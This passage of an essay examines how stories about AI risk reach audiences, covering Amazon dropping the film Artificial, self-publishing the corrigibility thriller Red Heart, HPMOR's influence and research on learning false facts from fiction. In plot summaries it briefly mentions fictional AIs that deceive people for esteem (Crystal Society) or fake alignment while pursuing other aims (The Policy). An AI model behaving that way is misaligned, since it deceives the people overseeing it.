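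Studios don't publish figures on how many projects they turn down, but if a project had a one-in-four chance at each of the five stages, only about one in a thousand would reach an audience. When executives reject a project, they usually just say no or never reply, so the writer doesn't find out whether the problem was the subject, the script or the budget.

### A series that never got past the script

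*Bequest* is a typical failure, except that its writer has described it in public. Keiran Harris, who produces a podcast about careers that do good, wrote a pilot and a ten-episode outline during the Covid pandemic. The series was about giving money away effectively, not AI, but Harris faced the same problem as someone who wants to make a popular show about alignment. Harris (2024) wanted viewers to learn about philanthropy the way *Mad Men* fans learned about advertising, because they liked the characters. Preaching puts viewers off, so the main ideas would not have appeared until the fourth or fifth episode.

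Harris compares trying to get a good television series made to buying a raffle ticket. Some impressive people liked the script and passed it on to industry contacts, but as far as Harris knows, none of the influential people ever read it.

Then, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a celebrated donor to the causes Harris wanted to promote, and later went to prison for fraud. The hero of *Bequest* had also committed serious crimes and wanted to give away more than a billion dollars. Harris shelved the project, expecting many people in the movement would now oppose even a brilliant version on Netflix.

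The last objection came from the series' natural supporters. Anyone who makes a film for a cause faces these extra gatekeepers, who care about the cause's reputation as well as the film. A film also takes years to make, and a plot that looked harmless when the writer started can look terrible by the time the film is ready.

### Why did Amazon drop *Artificial*?

The studio behind *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI, dropped the film when it was almost finished. The film follows Ilya Sutskever, a gifted and idealistic researcher, from a Toronto laboratory in 2003 to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. Its original screenwriter, Simon Rich, told the audience at the New York premiere that he had been concerned about AI since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers, according to *NYFF 2026* (Cheshire, 2026).

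Warner Bros. and Paramount both turned down Rich's script, and some executives called it "dull", according to a report by the news outlet Puck that the film blog World of Reel relayed. Courtenay Valenti of Amazon MGM, Amazon's studio, took it on. Fortune (2025) wrote in June that the studio was reportedly hurrying the film along, though it had not officially approved it or signed a director. Luca Guadagnino, who made *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, got the job, and filming finished that October. The film cost $40 million.

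Amazon's main business then grew much closer to OpenAI. It had already agreed to a $38 billion deal to run OpenAI's systems on its cloud services (The Independent, *Amazon drops Sam Altman movie after announcing OpenAI partnership*, 2026). On February 27, 2026, it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The Washington Times (2026) gives the terms as $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion later, on conditions that the companies didn't specify. The first $15 billion was 375 times the film's budget.

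Amazon MGM delayed *Artificial* to 2027, and a few weeks later, on June 19, dropped it. A spokesperson praised Guadagnino and said that the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio," but the studio didn't say why. According to TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Speaks Out on ‘Artificial’ Fallout*, the studio denied that the film's subject or tone had anything to do with the decision.

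A source familiar with Amazon's thinking told Puck that the finished film was significantly darker than Rich's script and Guadagnino's pitch. Mike Hopkins, who runs Prime Video and Amazon MGM, reportedly made the decision after seeing it. World of Reel also relayed this account, which contradicts the studio's denial about the film's tone.

The film may well have become darker, but its portrayal of Altman was never flattering. Dark Horizons' *More Details On Guadagnino’s “Artificial” Film* describes early drafts in which Altman, a "power hungry friend", betrays Sutskever. The critics who saw the film in October also disagree about its tone. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, calls it cold and sinister. Cheshire found it "sometimes quite funny" and didn't think it indicted the people building AI. Monica Barbaro, who plays OpenAI's former technology chief, accepts both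 "madcap comedy" and "horror story" as descriptions, according to The Playlist's *Monica Barbaro Says Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Is Both A “Madcap Comedy*.

Many people concluded that Amazon was protecting its investment. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* (2026), an analysis published on the day of the announcement, calls the decision the starkest example of a big technology company putting business interests ahead of creative freedom. Bogen reports the OpenAI connection as the reason but doesn't name a source. The A.V. Club's *Amazon abruptly drops Luca Guadagnino's movie about new "strategic partner" Sam Altman* is more careful, and describes observers as supplying an explanation that Amazon hadn't given.

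The inference is reasonable, because Amazon was willing to make an unflattering film about Altman in 2025, and the most obvious change between then and June 2026 was the investment. The darker tone is really part of the same explanation, since a harsh portrait of Altman is more awkward for a company that has just promised his firm billions.

But Amazon could also have had ordinary commercial doubts. Critics had derided *After the Hunt*, Guadagnino's previous film for the studio. Netflix and Focus Features both withdrew from contention for *Artificial*, which Amazon's investment can't directly explain. They may also have feared offending the technology industry, or they may have thought the film would lose money. The Washington Times, though, cites trade reports that test audiences in Los Angeles liked the film.

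Amazon also kept the film for almost four months after announcing the investment and then helped to find a buyer. A studio that wants to bury a film can refuse to release it, as Warner Bros. did in 2022 with *Batgirl*, which was nearly finished. Amazon had a conflict of interest, and it would be surprising if nobody there thought about it. But no published evidence shows that this conflict determined what Amazon did with the film, and these reports contain no claim that Altman or OpenAI asked for anything.

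### What happened to the film next

In an Italian television interview, Guadagnino compared the affair to *The Reagans*, a drama that CBS canceled in 2003 after pressure from Republicans and that then aired on a smaller channel. *Artificial* has done better so far. On June 30, 11 days after Amazon's announcement, the independent distributor Neon said it had bought the film after a bidding process. ABC News' *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (2026) reports that the deal covers worldwide rights and that Neon wouldn't disclose the price.

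According to *New 'Artificial' trailer* (Heath, 2026), the film reaches American cinemas on Christmas Day 2026, with a wide North American release on January 6 and a British one on January 22. Amazon had planned to release it in early 2027, so audiences may see it slightly sooner than planned. The dispute was also excellent publicity, and Bogen describes the premiere as the most sought-after screening in New York that week.

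A technology company may still be able to stop a film about AI. *Artificial* was nearly complete, with famous actors and a director whom other distributors wanted to work with, and its rejection made headlines. If an executive at Amazon or Apple quietly turned down a script for the same reason, the public wouldn't hear about it. Writers may also avoid the subject if they expect some of the richest buyers to refuse it. Nobody can count the films prevented in these ways, so the one visible case probably understates the problem, if there is one.

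Neon's choice of release date shows that a sympathetic distributor can have different priorities from someone who wants to warn the public. A month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cheshire left the premiere wishing that *Artificial* could open the next day, while people were discussing Coxon's warning. Neon chose Christmas because it wants to compete for Oscars. An Oscar campaign might well bring the film a bigger audience, but the public argument about AI will have moved on by then.

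### Ways around a major studio

Independent distributors can reach a lot of people. A24's *Marty Supreme* took nearly $200 million worldwide. But A24 and similar companies, such as Neon, which released the Oscar winners *Parasite* and *Anora*, choose films largely for their appeal to critics and awards voters. They could easily pass on a solid thriller about a runaway AI by an unknown director.

A campaign group can avoid distributors by paying for a short film and putting it online. The Future of Life Institute did this with *Slaughterbots*, which was also short enough to show at the UN weapons talks, where a two-hour drama would have been hard to fit in. The institute also didn't have to worry about what advertisers or a parent company would think of the plot.

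The institute later ran a contest for creative work about superintelligence, and one of the winners was Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom* (2024). It is set in a television writers' room, where the team has to make a superintelligent AI the villain of its next season. The writers keep proposing ways for the heroes to win, and a newcomer who understands machine learning keeps explaining why they wouldn't work. A film in which the machine is much cleverer than the heroes is left with hardly any plot. *Writing Doom* avoids this problem by making the writers' argument the plot, which takes only a few actors and a room to film.

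The organization that pays for these films is their gatekeeper. A writer whose story makes the campaigners look foolish, or concludes that the danger is exaggerated, would have to look elsewhere for money. View counts also make short films look more successful than they are, since a view may last only half a minute and people who already care about AI are more likely to click. Cinema audiences are usually smaller, but most people in them stay to the end.

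A project can also fall between a cheap video and a studio production. Elizabeth Cox founded an independent production company with a grant of about $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and made a series called *Ada*. The grant was a sixteenth of the budget of *Artificial*. One commenter on Harris's post worried, based on the trailer, that *Ada* falls into a "no mans land", costing far more than the online videos that spread by themselves but lacking the polish and publicity of a series on a major network. The commenter thinks environmentalists did better by slipping their ideas into stories that studios wanted to make anyway. This is plausible for films with environmental themes, but it means waiting for a studio to want the story.

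Scientists can help with such stories by advising screenwriters, which costs almost nothing. The US National Academy of Sciences runs the Science & Entertainment Exchange, which introduces scientists to screenwriters. Advice is most useful during development, when the plot can be changed by rewriting pages instead of refilming scenes. Willis Ware's advice to the writers of *WarGames* settled whether their plot was possible, and a conversation with a friend first got Rich worried about AI. But advisers have no veto, so filmmakers can keep an inaccurate machine if an accurate one would spoil the ending.

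### The documentary alternative

A filmmaker can also make a documentary instead of inventing a story. *The AI Doc* (2026) features interviews with leading AI executives, researchers and critics. Its director, Daniel Roher, began it when he was about to become a father and wondered what sort of world his child would live in. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) describes Roher as "really scared" by what he learned.

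A documentary like this depends on executives agreeing to be interviewed, and they can decline, or agree only because they expect to come across well. Guadagnino didn't need Altman's cooperation to make a film about him. But Roher's audience hears the warnings from the people building the technology, so the warnings are harder to dismiss as science fiction, which is how the Russian ambassador dismissed *Slaughterbots*.

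Documentaries seldom sell as many tickets as dramas with famous actors, but they can stay in the news longer. Roher was still giving interviews about *The AI Doc* in October, months after its release, because a series of hacks and other incidents involving AI had made the subject more urgent. He appeared with Tristan Harris, a campaigner featured in the film, who argued in the interview that companies and countries are caught in an arms race. *Artificial* hasn't opened yet, so it is too early to compare the two films' audiences. A fair comparison would have to include people who see only the trailers and interviews, since they usually far outnumber those who see the film.

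### Can AI tools replace a studio?

If a writer could generate a convincing film at home, most of the gatekeepers would lose their power over whether it got made. TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*, published in October 2026, reports that Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded the studio DreamWorks, is launching a studio to make films and television with AI. He said AI output had been "slop" until a couple of months earlier, and he now expects lower costs to lead to more films and new kinds of storytelling.

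*The Gifted*, a trailer generated with AI, won the Future Vision XPRIZE, which puts $2.5 million towards turning it into a feature film. So one of the year's most successful AI-made projects still needed a jury's approval and a budget that few writers could raise themselves. The competition was also only for optimistic science fiction, so it wouldn't have helped a writer whose story was a warning.

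Cheaper production mostly removes the need for finance, but a film still needs an audience, and finding one may become harder because many more films will compete for viewers' time. Streaming services and the recommendation systems of video sites then determine what people see, and some of these services and sites also belong to technology companies.

The owners of the AI tools are gatekeepers too. They can stop their tools from depicting real people, for example, which would rule out using them for a drama about Sam Altman. If Amazon turned down a script about AI companies, a writer who used an AI company's video tool instead would gain little independence. Models that people can download and run themselves avoid this problem, if they are good enough.

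### What the label "written by AI" does to a story

Audiences may also react badly when they learn that an AI made something. *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) tested this with short stories, all written by people. The researchers told half of the readers that an AI had written them and the other half that the author was Mika J. Baker, an invented person. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what readers believed about the author, not from the quality of the writing.

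In the first experiment, 325 people in Germany read a story about a couple either saying a final goodbye or running late for a flight. On a scale from 1 to 7, average absorption was 4.35 for readers who thought an AI had written the story and 4.91 for those who thought a person had. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 67% of readers who thought a person wrote the story were more absorbed than the average reader who thought an AI did. The label didn't significantly affect whether people wanted to share the story. The researchers had expected the AI label to make the stories feel eerier, but it made them feel slightly less eerie, perhaps because readers were less absorbed.

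The second experiment, with 489 Americans, compared everyday stories with two science fiction stories, one about a girl's conversation with a sentient robot and the other about a woman sent to a wasteland called Robot Country. The AI label again made readers less absorbed in the everyday stories. The drop was much smaller for the science fiction stories and narrowly missed statistical significance. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers consider an AI better qualified to write about robots and the future than about a family dinner.

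There is a more ordinary explanation, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI to tell stories about AI. Readers who believed a human wrote the stories were less absorbed in the science fiction than in the everyday stories, so there was less absorption for the label to reduce. A result that only just misses statistical significance also doesn't show that the label has no effect on science fiction. Readers' general attitude to AI made no clear difference, which suggests that writers can't avoid the problem by aiming at enthusiasts.

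The effect on a real audience could be smaller. The first experiment excluded 71 people who couldn't correctly say who was supposed to have written the story, and viewers at home often notice the credits no more than those people noticed the label. The stories were all under 450 words, and a long, gripping one might make people forget about its author. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who have since seen a lot of AI-made material could have become more tolerant or more hostile.

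TechRadar describes audiences as turning against AI films and looking for films made by real people, just as Hollywood invests heavily in the technology. What people say about AI films only roughly predicts what they will watch, and viewers can also spot AI from odd faces or movements, whatever the credits say. Hiding the use of AI could be a bigger problem for a film that warns about deceptive machines, because viewers who found out later would have a good reason to trust the warning less.

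## How can a novelist reach readers without a studio?

A novelist can put a book on sale worldwide without anyone's permission. Writing it takes a lot of time but little money, and online shops print copies as people order them. Getting people to order them is much harder, as Max Harms found with *Red Heart* (2025). He published his essay on the power of fiction to mark the novel's release.

### What *Red Heart* tries to teach

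Harms has worked since 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to his MIRI staff profile, *Max Harms*, his main subject is corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to stay under its human operators' control. Almost any other goal would give a capable machine some reason to avoid being switched off. Harms therefore proposes making corrigibility the machine's only goal, so that it helps its operators understand it, correct it and shut it down.

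The novel turns this proposal into a spy story. Chen Bai, who left China years ago, returns to steal research for the CIA from a secret government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou. He gets in by posing as an alignment expert and finds that the laboratory has built Yunna, an AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. One short scene shows that a perfectly controllable machine would make a terrible friend. Bai tells Yunna something embarrassing and asks it not to tell the man it answers to, and Yunna replies that it will report both the remark and his attempt to keep it secret.

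Harms doesn't claim that the proposal would work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said that an almost corrigible AI might help its operators fix its remaining flaws. But its leftover goals might also give it a reason to get rid of its corrigibility, and Harms calls it an open question which effect is stronger. One reader who loved the novel still found a corrigible AI hard to believe in, since nobody knows how to give an AI system a goal of their choosing.

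The book is also an argument against arms races. Harms began with a Chinese spy in an American project, got bored with "a bunch of Bay Area nerds", and made the spy American and the project Chinese. He thinks it is foolish to race to build such a machine just because someone worse might build it first, though he worries that some readers will conclude the opposite. He had to invent the premise that the Chinese government took advanced AI very seriously in the late 2010s, but he tried to make everything after that follow realistically.

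Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the novel *Red Heart* on his blog Bayesian Investor in 2025, read it mainly for its treatment of corrigibility. He called it a decent depiction of corrigibility but no substitute for more rigorous technical writing. He wanted much more about whom a corrigible AI should obey, which matters because such an AI is only as good as the people in charge of it. He also couldn't tell how fast Yunna, the novel's AI, was improving, because the characters talk about urgency but its trainers are hardly ever surprised by what it can do.

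The novel gives newcomers the main idea and one of its difficulties but not enough to judge whether the idea is right, which is reasonable for a thriller.

### Why Harms published it himself

Harms thought *Red Heart* might appeal to more people than his earlier books, so in early 2025 he wrote to literary agents. Very few were interested, and most gave no reason. One told him that a white man with a novel about China would struggle to find a publisher and would probably need a Chinese co-author. She estimated, optimistically, that the book might reach shops in 2027.

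This is Harms's own account, and we can't tell from one agent's explanation what the others thought. They may have doubted that a thriller about alignment would sell, or not liked the writing. Several Chinese people read the book before publication and found it broadly authentic. One, the translator Alexis Wu, praised its familiarity with Chinese habits and tastes. That might have reassured a publisher who had asked for the manuscript.

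Harms decided that 2027 was too late. He had started writing in late 2024, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a model that rivaled American ones. "Reality's scooping me!" he remembers thinking. He published the book himself on November 3, 2025, at least 14 months earlier than the agent had estimated. Waiting might have hurt the book less than he feared, because the story begins in an alternate version of October 2023 and would have been a period piece anyway. But readers in 2027 would have been much less startled that an AI could do Yunna's work.

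*Red Heart* was also his fourth novel, so he already knew how to publish one. He thinks a competent author, or one with a team, can match the quality of a traditional publisher. But soon after publication, the book had only one review on Goodreads, while *Crystal Society*, the first book of his earlier trilogy, had 81. People who wrote about *Red Heart* mostly liked it, but they tended to already follow AI safety, and at least one disclosed being a friend of his.

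### Easy to publish, hard to find

The number of audiobooks is growing much faster than the money people spend on them. Books in Motion's *Archive for July 2026* (2026) reports a trade association's survey in which publishers reported more than 750,000 active titles in 2025, 43% more than in 2024. Revenue rose by only 9%, to $2.43 billion, or about $3,200 per title, down from about $4,250 the year before. Bestsellers take a large share of revenue, so most titles must earn far less than the average.

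Synthetic voices probably explain some of the growth in audiobooks, since an author no longer has to hire an actor or rent a recording studio. Harms used them for the *Red Heart* audiobook, and told listeners who didn't want to wait for it to paste the text into a speech app. AI also helps people write books faster. As with films, cheaper production means more competition.

Reliable sales figures for self-published novels are scarce because shops don't release them and few authors do. *How Many Copies Of My Books Have I Sold?* (Lam, 2026) reports that Lam's most popular book, a murder mystery, had sold just over 200 copies. One author's sales can't represent the whole industry, but Lam was delighted with that figure, and many self-published authors would be too.

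The pseudonymous writer queelius has published *The Policy*, a novel about an AI that learns to look perfectly aligned while pursuing other aims. The later essay "Self-Publishing Into the Void" suggests that gatekeepers might have improved queelius's books or stopped them altogether. This is a fair point, because agents and editors reject many bad books as well as good ones, and readers who avoid self-published novels are partly protecting themselves from the bad ones.

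Without a publisher's publicity, an author relies on readers to tell other readers. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, Harms, writing as raelifin, told his newsletter's subscribers that reviews and word of mouth "make or break a book's success." Suppose 200 people read a novel at launch, and each reader persuades, on average, half a person to read it. Those 200 bring in 100 more, who bring in 50, and so on, for a total of 400 readers. If each reader instead brings in 0.9 of a person, the total is 2,000. If each brings in more than one, the readership keeps growing until there are no suitable readers left. A small difference in how eagerly people recommend a book can therefore make a large difference to its sales, and an author can't do much to change that eagerness after the book is finished.

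### A free serial about Harry Potter

Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (*HPMOR*) is by far the most successful novel in this field, though it isn't about AI. It is fan fiction in which Harry, raised by an adoptive father who is a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the first chapter appeared on February 28, 2010, and the last on March 14, 2015. The book is about 2,000 pages long.

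Yudkowsky couldn't sell *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, because other people own the rights to Harry Potter, so anyone could read it for free. Millions of people already loved the characters, and, as with *AI 2027*, a fan could recommend the story by sending a link. Serial publication also gave fans something to discuss for five years, whereas most novels get a few weeks of attention at best.

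But giving a book away isn't enough. Harms gave away *Crystal Society* with very little publicity, and it never found anything like Yudkowsky's audience. Yudkowsky had a famous character and a following of his own, since he had started the website LessWrong a year before the first chapter came out. *Virtua*'s German author translated the thriller, about a race to build advanced AI, into English and offered it free on a forum. Readers there sent comments that improved the book, and the author then published it on Amazon. Sharing a draft with a few hundred interested people is a good way to improve a book, but it doesn't supply a mass audience.

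Fans then spread the book in print. In Russia, a crowdfunding campaign paid for 21,000 copies, each in three hardcover volumes. The organizers sent more than 2,000 to libraries. They also sent copies to about 1,500 current and former students who had won national or international olympiads in mathematics, computing and science, which cost around $5 each to deliver. When the organizers reported on the campaign, they had distributed about 15,000 copies and didn't know what to do with the remaining 6,000.

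### Did it bring people into AI safety?

*HPMOR*, a work of fan fiction, brought people to LessWrong. In an early survey of roughly 1,200 of the site's users, 22% said the novel had led them there, compared with 23.5% for links from other blogs and 12% for friends. But LessWrong covers many subjects, and plenty of its users never get involved in AI research.

Some evidence suggests that fiction can also influence careers. Harms lists three AI researchers, Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász, who have cited *HPMOR* as central to their involvement in reducing existential risk. The organizer of the Russian campaign says that almost everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety came to it through the book. He calls this anecdotal, and someone who has spent years mailing out copies is more likely to hear from people who liked it. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist agreed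 that the book was part of their own path into AI safety. Another medalist replied that olympiad winners weren't an especially useful audience and that sending them the book had no value.

People often mention a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking, where a group played a game of looking for questions that would split them in half. The first question that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" Someone who was there told this story about 11 years later in a comment on Harms's essay.

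Even if the memory is accurate, it concerns one group of unknown size at an event for people who liked rationality workshops. "Here" meant the reunion, not a job in AI safety. Someone could also say yes because the book was their first contact with these ideas, which is very different from saying they would never have come without it. The story is good evidence that *HPMOR* was important to that community in 2014, but weak evidence about who went on to do alignment research.

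In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, the essay he used to launch his novel, Harms calls *HPMOR* "arguably" more important to the community's growth than the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of nonfiction essays. But in a footnote he says he is skeptical of this and "could see it going either way." He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and when people tell him how they got involved, he doesn't notice a clear tendency towards either *HPMOR* or the Sequences. His doubt carries some weight because he was promoting a novel and had reason to favor fiction.

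The Russian organizer thinks the story about wizards leads people to alignment research because it makes them want to save the world and see this as something a person can do. The specific ideas matter less. Readers who like the novel look up its author and find the essays about AI. If this is right, an author who wants recruits may not need to put AI in the story, but does need somewhere to send interested readers.

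In *Crystal Society*, an android runs on a crystal computer, and its AI has split into several minds with different goals. The humans in charge don't know this. The narrator, Face, wants as much human esteem as possible and deceives people to get it. Yudkowsky has said the series belongs to "a very tiny subset of AI stories that are not bloody stupid."

Harms says that multiple people in AI safety credit the book with alerting them to the danger. One reader commented on his essay that the trilogy was a major reason for their concern, because it helped them understand a few important concepts and led them to Nick Bostrom's nonfiction.

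### The readers nobody hears from

Suppose 100 alignment researchers say that a novel started them on their careers. That is one in ten readers if 1,000 people read the novel, but only one in 10,000 if a million did. The higher rate would be a strong reason for everyone concerned about AI to write novels. But we can't tell the rate from the testimonials alone, because readers the novel didn't affect have no reason to come forward.

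Some readers may also have been put off. A person who found the hero of *HPMOR* insufferable might avoid the whole subject for years. In 2020 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 promising people, most of whom worked on or were interested in humanity's long-term future, including the risks from AI. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories" and notes that anyone wholly repelled wouldn't have been in the sample.

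The survey is still useful for comparing the influences that successful people remember. When asked about their few largest influences, respondents gave about 40% of the credit to organizations, 30% to people they had dealt with, 15% to books, blogs and other written or recorded work, and 10% to groups and discussion sites. Yudkowsky's work was among the most influential, but that result combines his fiction and his essays. Organizations and works associated with the rationality community drew negative reactions more often than others, although some had a large positive effect overall.

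These respondents first came across such ideas at an average age of about 20, and thought 16 would have been better for them. Teenagers read a lot of fan fiction and very few technical reports, which favors novels. But the preference for 16 may not show that it is a better age, since people who are glad they found something usually wish they had found it earlier.

Some of the recruits might also have come without the book, since people who enjoy 2,000 pages about a boy applying the scientific method to spells could well have found LessWrong on their own.

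The Russian organizers have contact details for all 1,500 olympiad winners who got the book, so they could ask everyone what they went on to do, including those who never opened it. They would learn more from this than from any collection of testimonials. So far they have made little use of the list. In one email, they told students still at school about a fellowship, and a couple of them became fellows.

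A follow-up wouldn't settle the question either, because these students had asked for the book and some had already read it. A better test would give copies by lottery to some future applicants who haven't read the book, and compare them with those who don't get one. If 1% of such students would enter AI safety without the book and 3% with it, the test would need about 765 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organizers have already reached about that many people in total. However, students who don't get a copy could still read the book free online.

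### Publishers, grants, podcasts and endorsements

Unlike Harms, a traditional publisher can get a book onto shop tables and in front of newspaper critics, and it pays for editing and publicity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which a major publisher brought out in September 2025, found a far larger audience than *Red Heart*. Its authors were already well known, and it is mostly argument, so the publisher was not the only reason. Publishers give most new novels very little publicity, and an unknown writer could wait two years for a contract and still have to do the marketing.

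Grants can pay for a writer's time or for printing, but they don't make people want to read. In 2019 a funder approved $28,000 to give copies of *HPMOR* to contestants at mathematical olympiads, separately from the Russian campaign. The applicant expected a four-volume set to cost $34 to $40 for one of the competitions, and at that price the grant would have bought about 700 to 800 sets. Critics objected that the book was already free online and that an unrequested two-kilogram parcel might be a nuisance. One suggested printing only the first 17 chapters, since anyone who was hooked would finish the book online. That seems sensible, because the grant would then pay only for the printing needed to get readers interested.

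A grant would make more sense for a writer who has a good draft but no time to finish it. It would be much smaller than the $2.5 million behind *Ada*, the series from Elizabeth Cox's production company. But funders would find it hard to pick the right writer. Almost any educated person can write a readable essay, but most first attempts at fiction are painful to read, and an expert on AI may not be able to tell good fiction from bad.

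Podcasts reach people who are willing to listen to a long conversation, so they suit a book that takes many hours to read. The 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin called *Red Heart* "incredibly gripping", although he had read only the first 20%. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, recommended it as realistic and timely in the episode *AI Corrigibility Debate*, but would have liked more "fireworks". He especially liked a scene in which Bai gives Yunna an intelligence test, and was surprised at how badly ChatGPT did when he tried the test on it.

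In both episodes, the novel comes up about two hours in, after a long discussion of corrigibility. The people still listening by then are probably the most likely to buy the book, but they also need it least. Newsletters have the same limitation, since subscribers have already shown an interest. The essay did better. LessWrong's moderators featured it, the site emailed it to subscribers, and at least one novelist discovered Harms that way. An essay is easier to share than a 381-page novel and can also advertise it, but it still needs an editor or moderator who likes it.

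Endorsements help strangers decide whom to trust. The *Red Heart* page (2025) on NetGalley, a site that offers advance copies to reviewers, has five endorsements. Four are from people who work in AI, including Xerxes Dotiwalla, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, who praises the book's "grounded and realistic treatment" of alignment and geopolitics. Another of the four is from a "senior AI executive" called Zhang San, which is probably a pseudonym, since Chinese speakers use the name much as Americans use John Doe.

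None of the five endorsements is from a novelist or a newspaper. A researcher's approval is the right recommendation for an engineer who has seen too many unrealistic robots in fiction, but someone looking for a good thriller would rather hear from a thriller writer. An author should therefore decide which of these readers to reach before asking anyone for a quotation.

Harms advises writing fiction alongside useful technical work rather than trying to live on it. He tells people with something good to post it online instead of waiting for an agent, to show it to readers who will be blunt, and to think about money only after it has had some success. This advice suits people who, like Harms, already have a salary from an AI safety organization, but it is less useful to talented novelists who don't, even though they may be better at the hard part, writing good fiction.

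### How much attention is a novel worth?

A rough way to compare a novel with a film is to multiply the size of the audience by the time each person spends. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 people each spend 8 hours on a novel, and 5 million people each watch a 2-hour film. The novel gets 40,000 hours of attention and the film gets 10 million, or 250 times as many.

Eight hours is a reasonable guess at how long a book of this length takes to read. The *Red Heart* audiobook runs 12 hours and 4 minutes (Apple Books, 2026), and most people read faster than a narrator speaks. Even if every reader took 12 hours, the film would still get 167 times as much attention as the book, and the difference would be larger if many readers gave up after a few chapters.

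This calculation overstates the film's advantage because it assumes the film gets made. If only one film project in a thousand reached an audience of that size, a new script's expected viewing time would be 10,000 hours, a quarter of the novel's reading time. The two would be equal if the script had a one in 250 chance of reaching that audience. A novel can also fail. With 200 readers, about the number of copies Lam's most popular book sold, it would get only 1,600 hours.

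If the imaginary film cost $40 million, the budget of *Artificial*, each hour of attention would cost $4. The novel would match that if it cost $160,000, and most novels cost much less, even counting the author's time. But ticket sales may repay a film's investors, and a campaigner with $40 million can't commission 250 novels and expect each to find 5,000 readers.

Someone who wants voters to support a law probably needs to reach millions of people, so the film's lead in hours matters a lot. Recruiting a few more alignment researchers requires very few people, but they must be the right ones. The number of recruits is the size of the audience multiplied by the share who could do the work and by the share of those who then change careers. The figures in the table are again invented, and they assume that the novel reaches technically minded readers and is long enough to explain the problem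 to them.

| | Novel | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Hours of attention | 40,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who could do the work | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People who could do the work | 250 | 500 |
| Share of those who change career | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Recruits | 5 | 0.5 |

On these figures, the novel recruits ten times as many people as the film, with a 250th of the attention. But the result depends heavily on guesses. If one film viewer in 1,000 could do the work, instead of one in 10,000, the film would recruit five people, as many as the novel.

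The novel may also add fewer researchers than it recruits, because many of its readers might have become researchers anyway. Most of them already know a podcast host or a forum that recommends such books. If nine in ten recruits would have entered the field without the novel, five recruits would add only half a researcher on average. The film's audience has fewer other ways to hear about alignment, so more of its recruits might be people who would not otherwise have joined the field.

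## How can a story mislead or discourage its audience?

A story can leave people worse informed if they later remember its inventions as facts. Max Harms read a science fiction novel in which the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World. A few years later, he remembered this as a surprising fact about the real world and told it to a high-status stranger at a party, which he calls one of his most mortifying memories.

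### Learning false facts from fiction

Elizabeth Marsh, a psychologist at Duke University, has studied mistakes like this in the laboratory. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained true and false claims about the real world. On a general knowledge test soon afterwards, people often gave the answers they had read, right or wrong. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. People knew they were using the stories, but they also became more convinced that they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story.

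Knowing the right answer does little to protect people from errors in a story. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people general knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, people repeated errors from the stories on questions they had already answered correctly, including those they had been most confident about. The errors affected people's answers as much when they had known the fact as when they hadn't.

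Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning readers about errors in stories made no difference to how many they learned. Simplifying the stories from a 12th-grade to a 6th-grade reading level, in case difficult prose left readers too busy to check facts, didn't help either. Readers learned fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013), they still later repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted.

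In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) got better results by having readers correct a story's errors. They adapted "The Kidnapping", the 19-page story that Appel and Richter had used in Cologne, so that its characters made false claims, such as that seat belts don't save lives. In the first experiment, 28 students made twice as many mistakes about a subject if they had read a false claim about it rather than a true one. When readers had to correct the errors as they read, they made far fewer mistakes. Correcting an error probably helps because it makes people recall what they already know, whereas only reading it leaves them with a fresh memory of the false claim.

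People don't believe everything in a story, though. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* describes experiments in Britain and Belgium in which people watched an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series full of government cover-ups. They enjoyed it, but it didn't make them more likely to believe in conspiracy theories. Viewers may be more skeptical of claims they recognize as controversial than of small details. If so, someone could finish a novel about AI still doubting that AI will kill everyone, but with a false idea of how engineers train it.

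Harms also worries most about errors in a story's background, especially about psychology, sociology and economics, where readers are slow to notice them. He advises authors to draw attention to whatever they are unsure of, and to get readers thinking about it before the story gives an answer. He believes this can encourage readers to look for the truth even if the author's answer is wrong.

This is more promising than a general warning, because it makes readers think at the right moment. But Rapp's readers could correct the claim about seat belts because they already knew it was wrong, and most people know too little about AI to do the same. Rapp and colleagues also cite research in which pointing out possible errors to readers didn't help.

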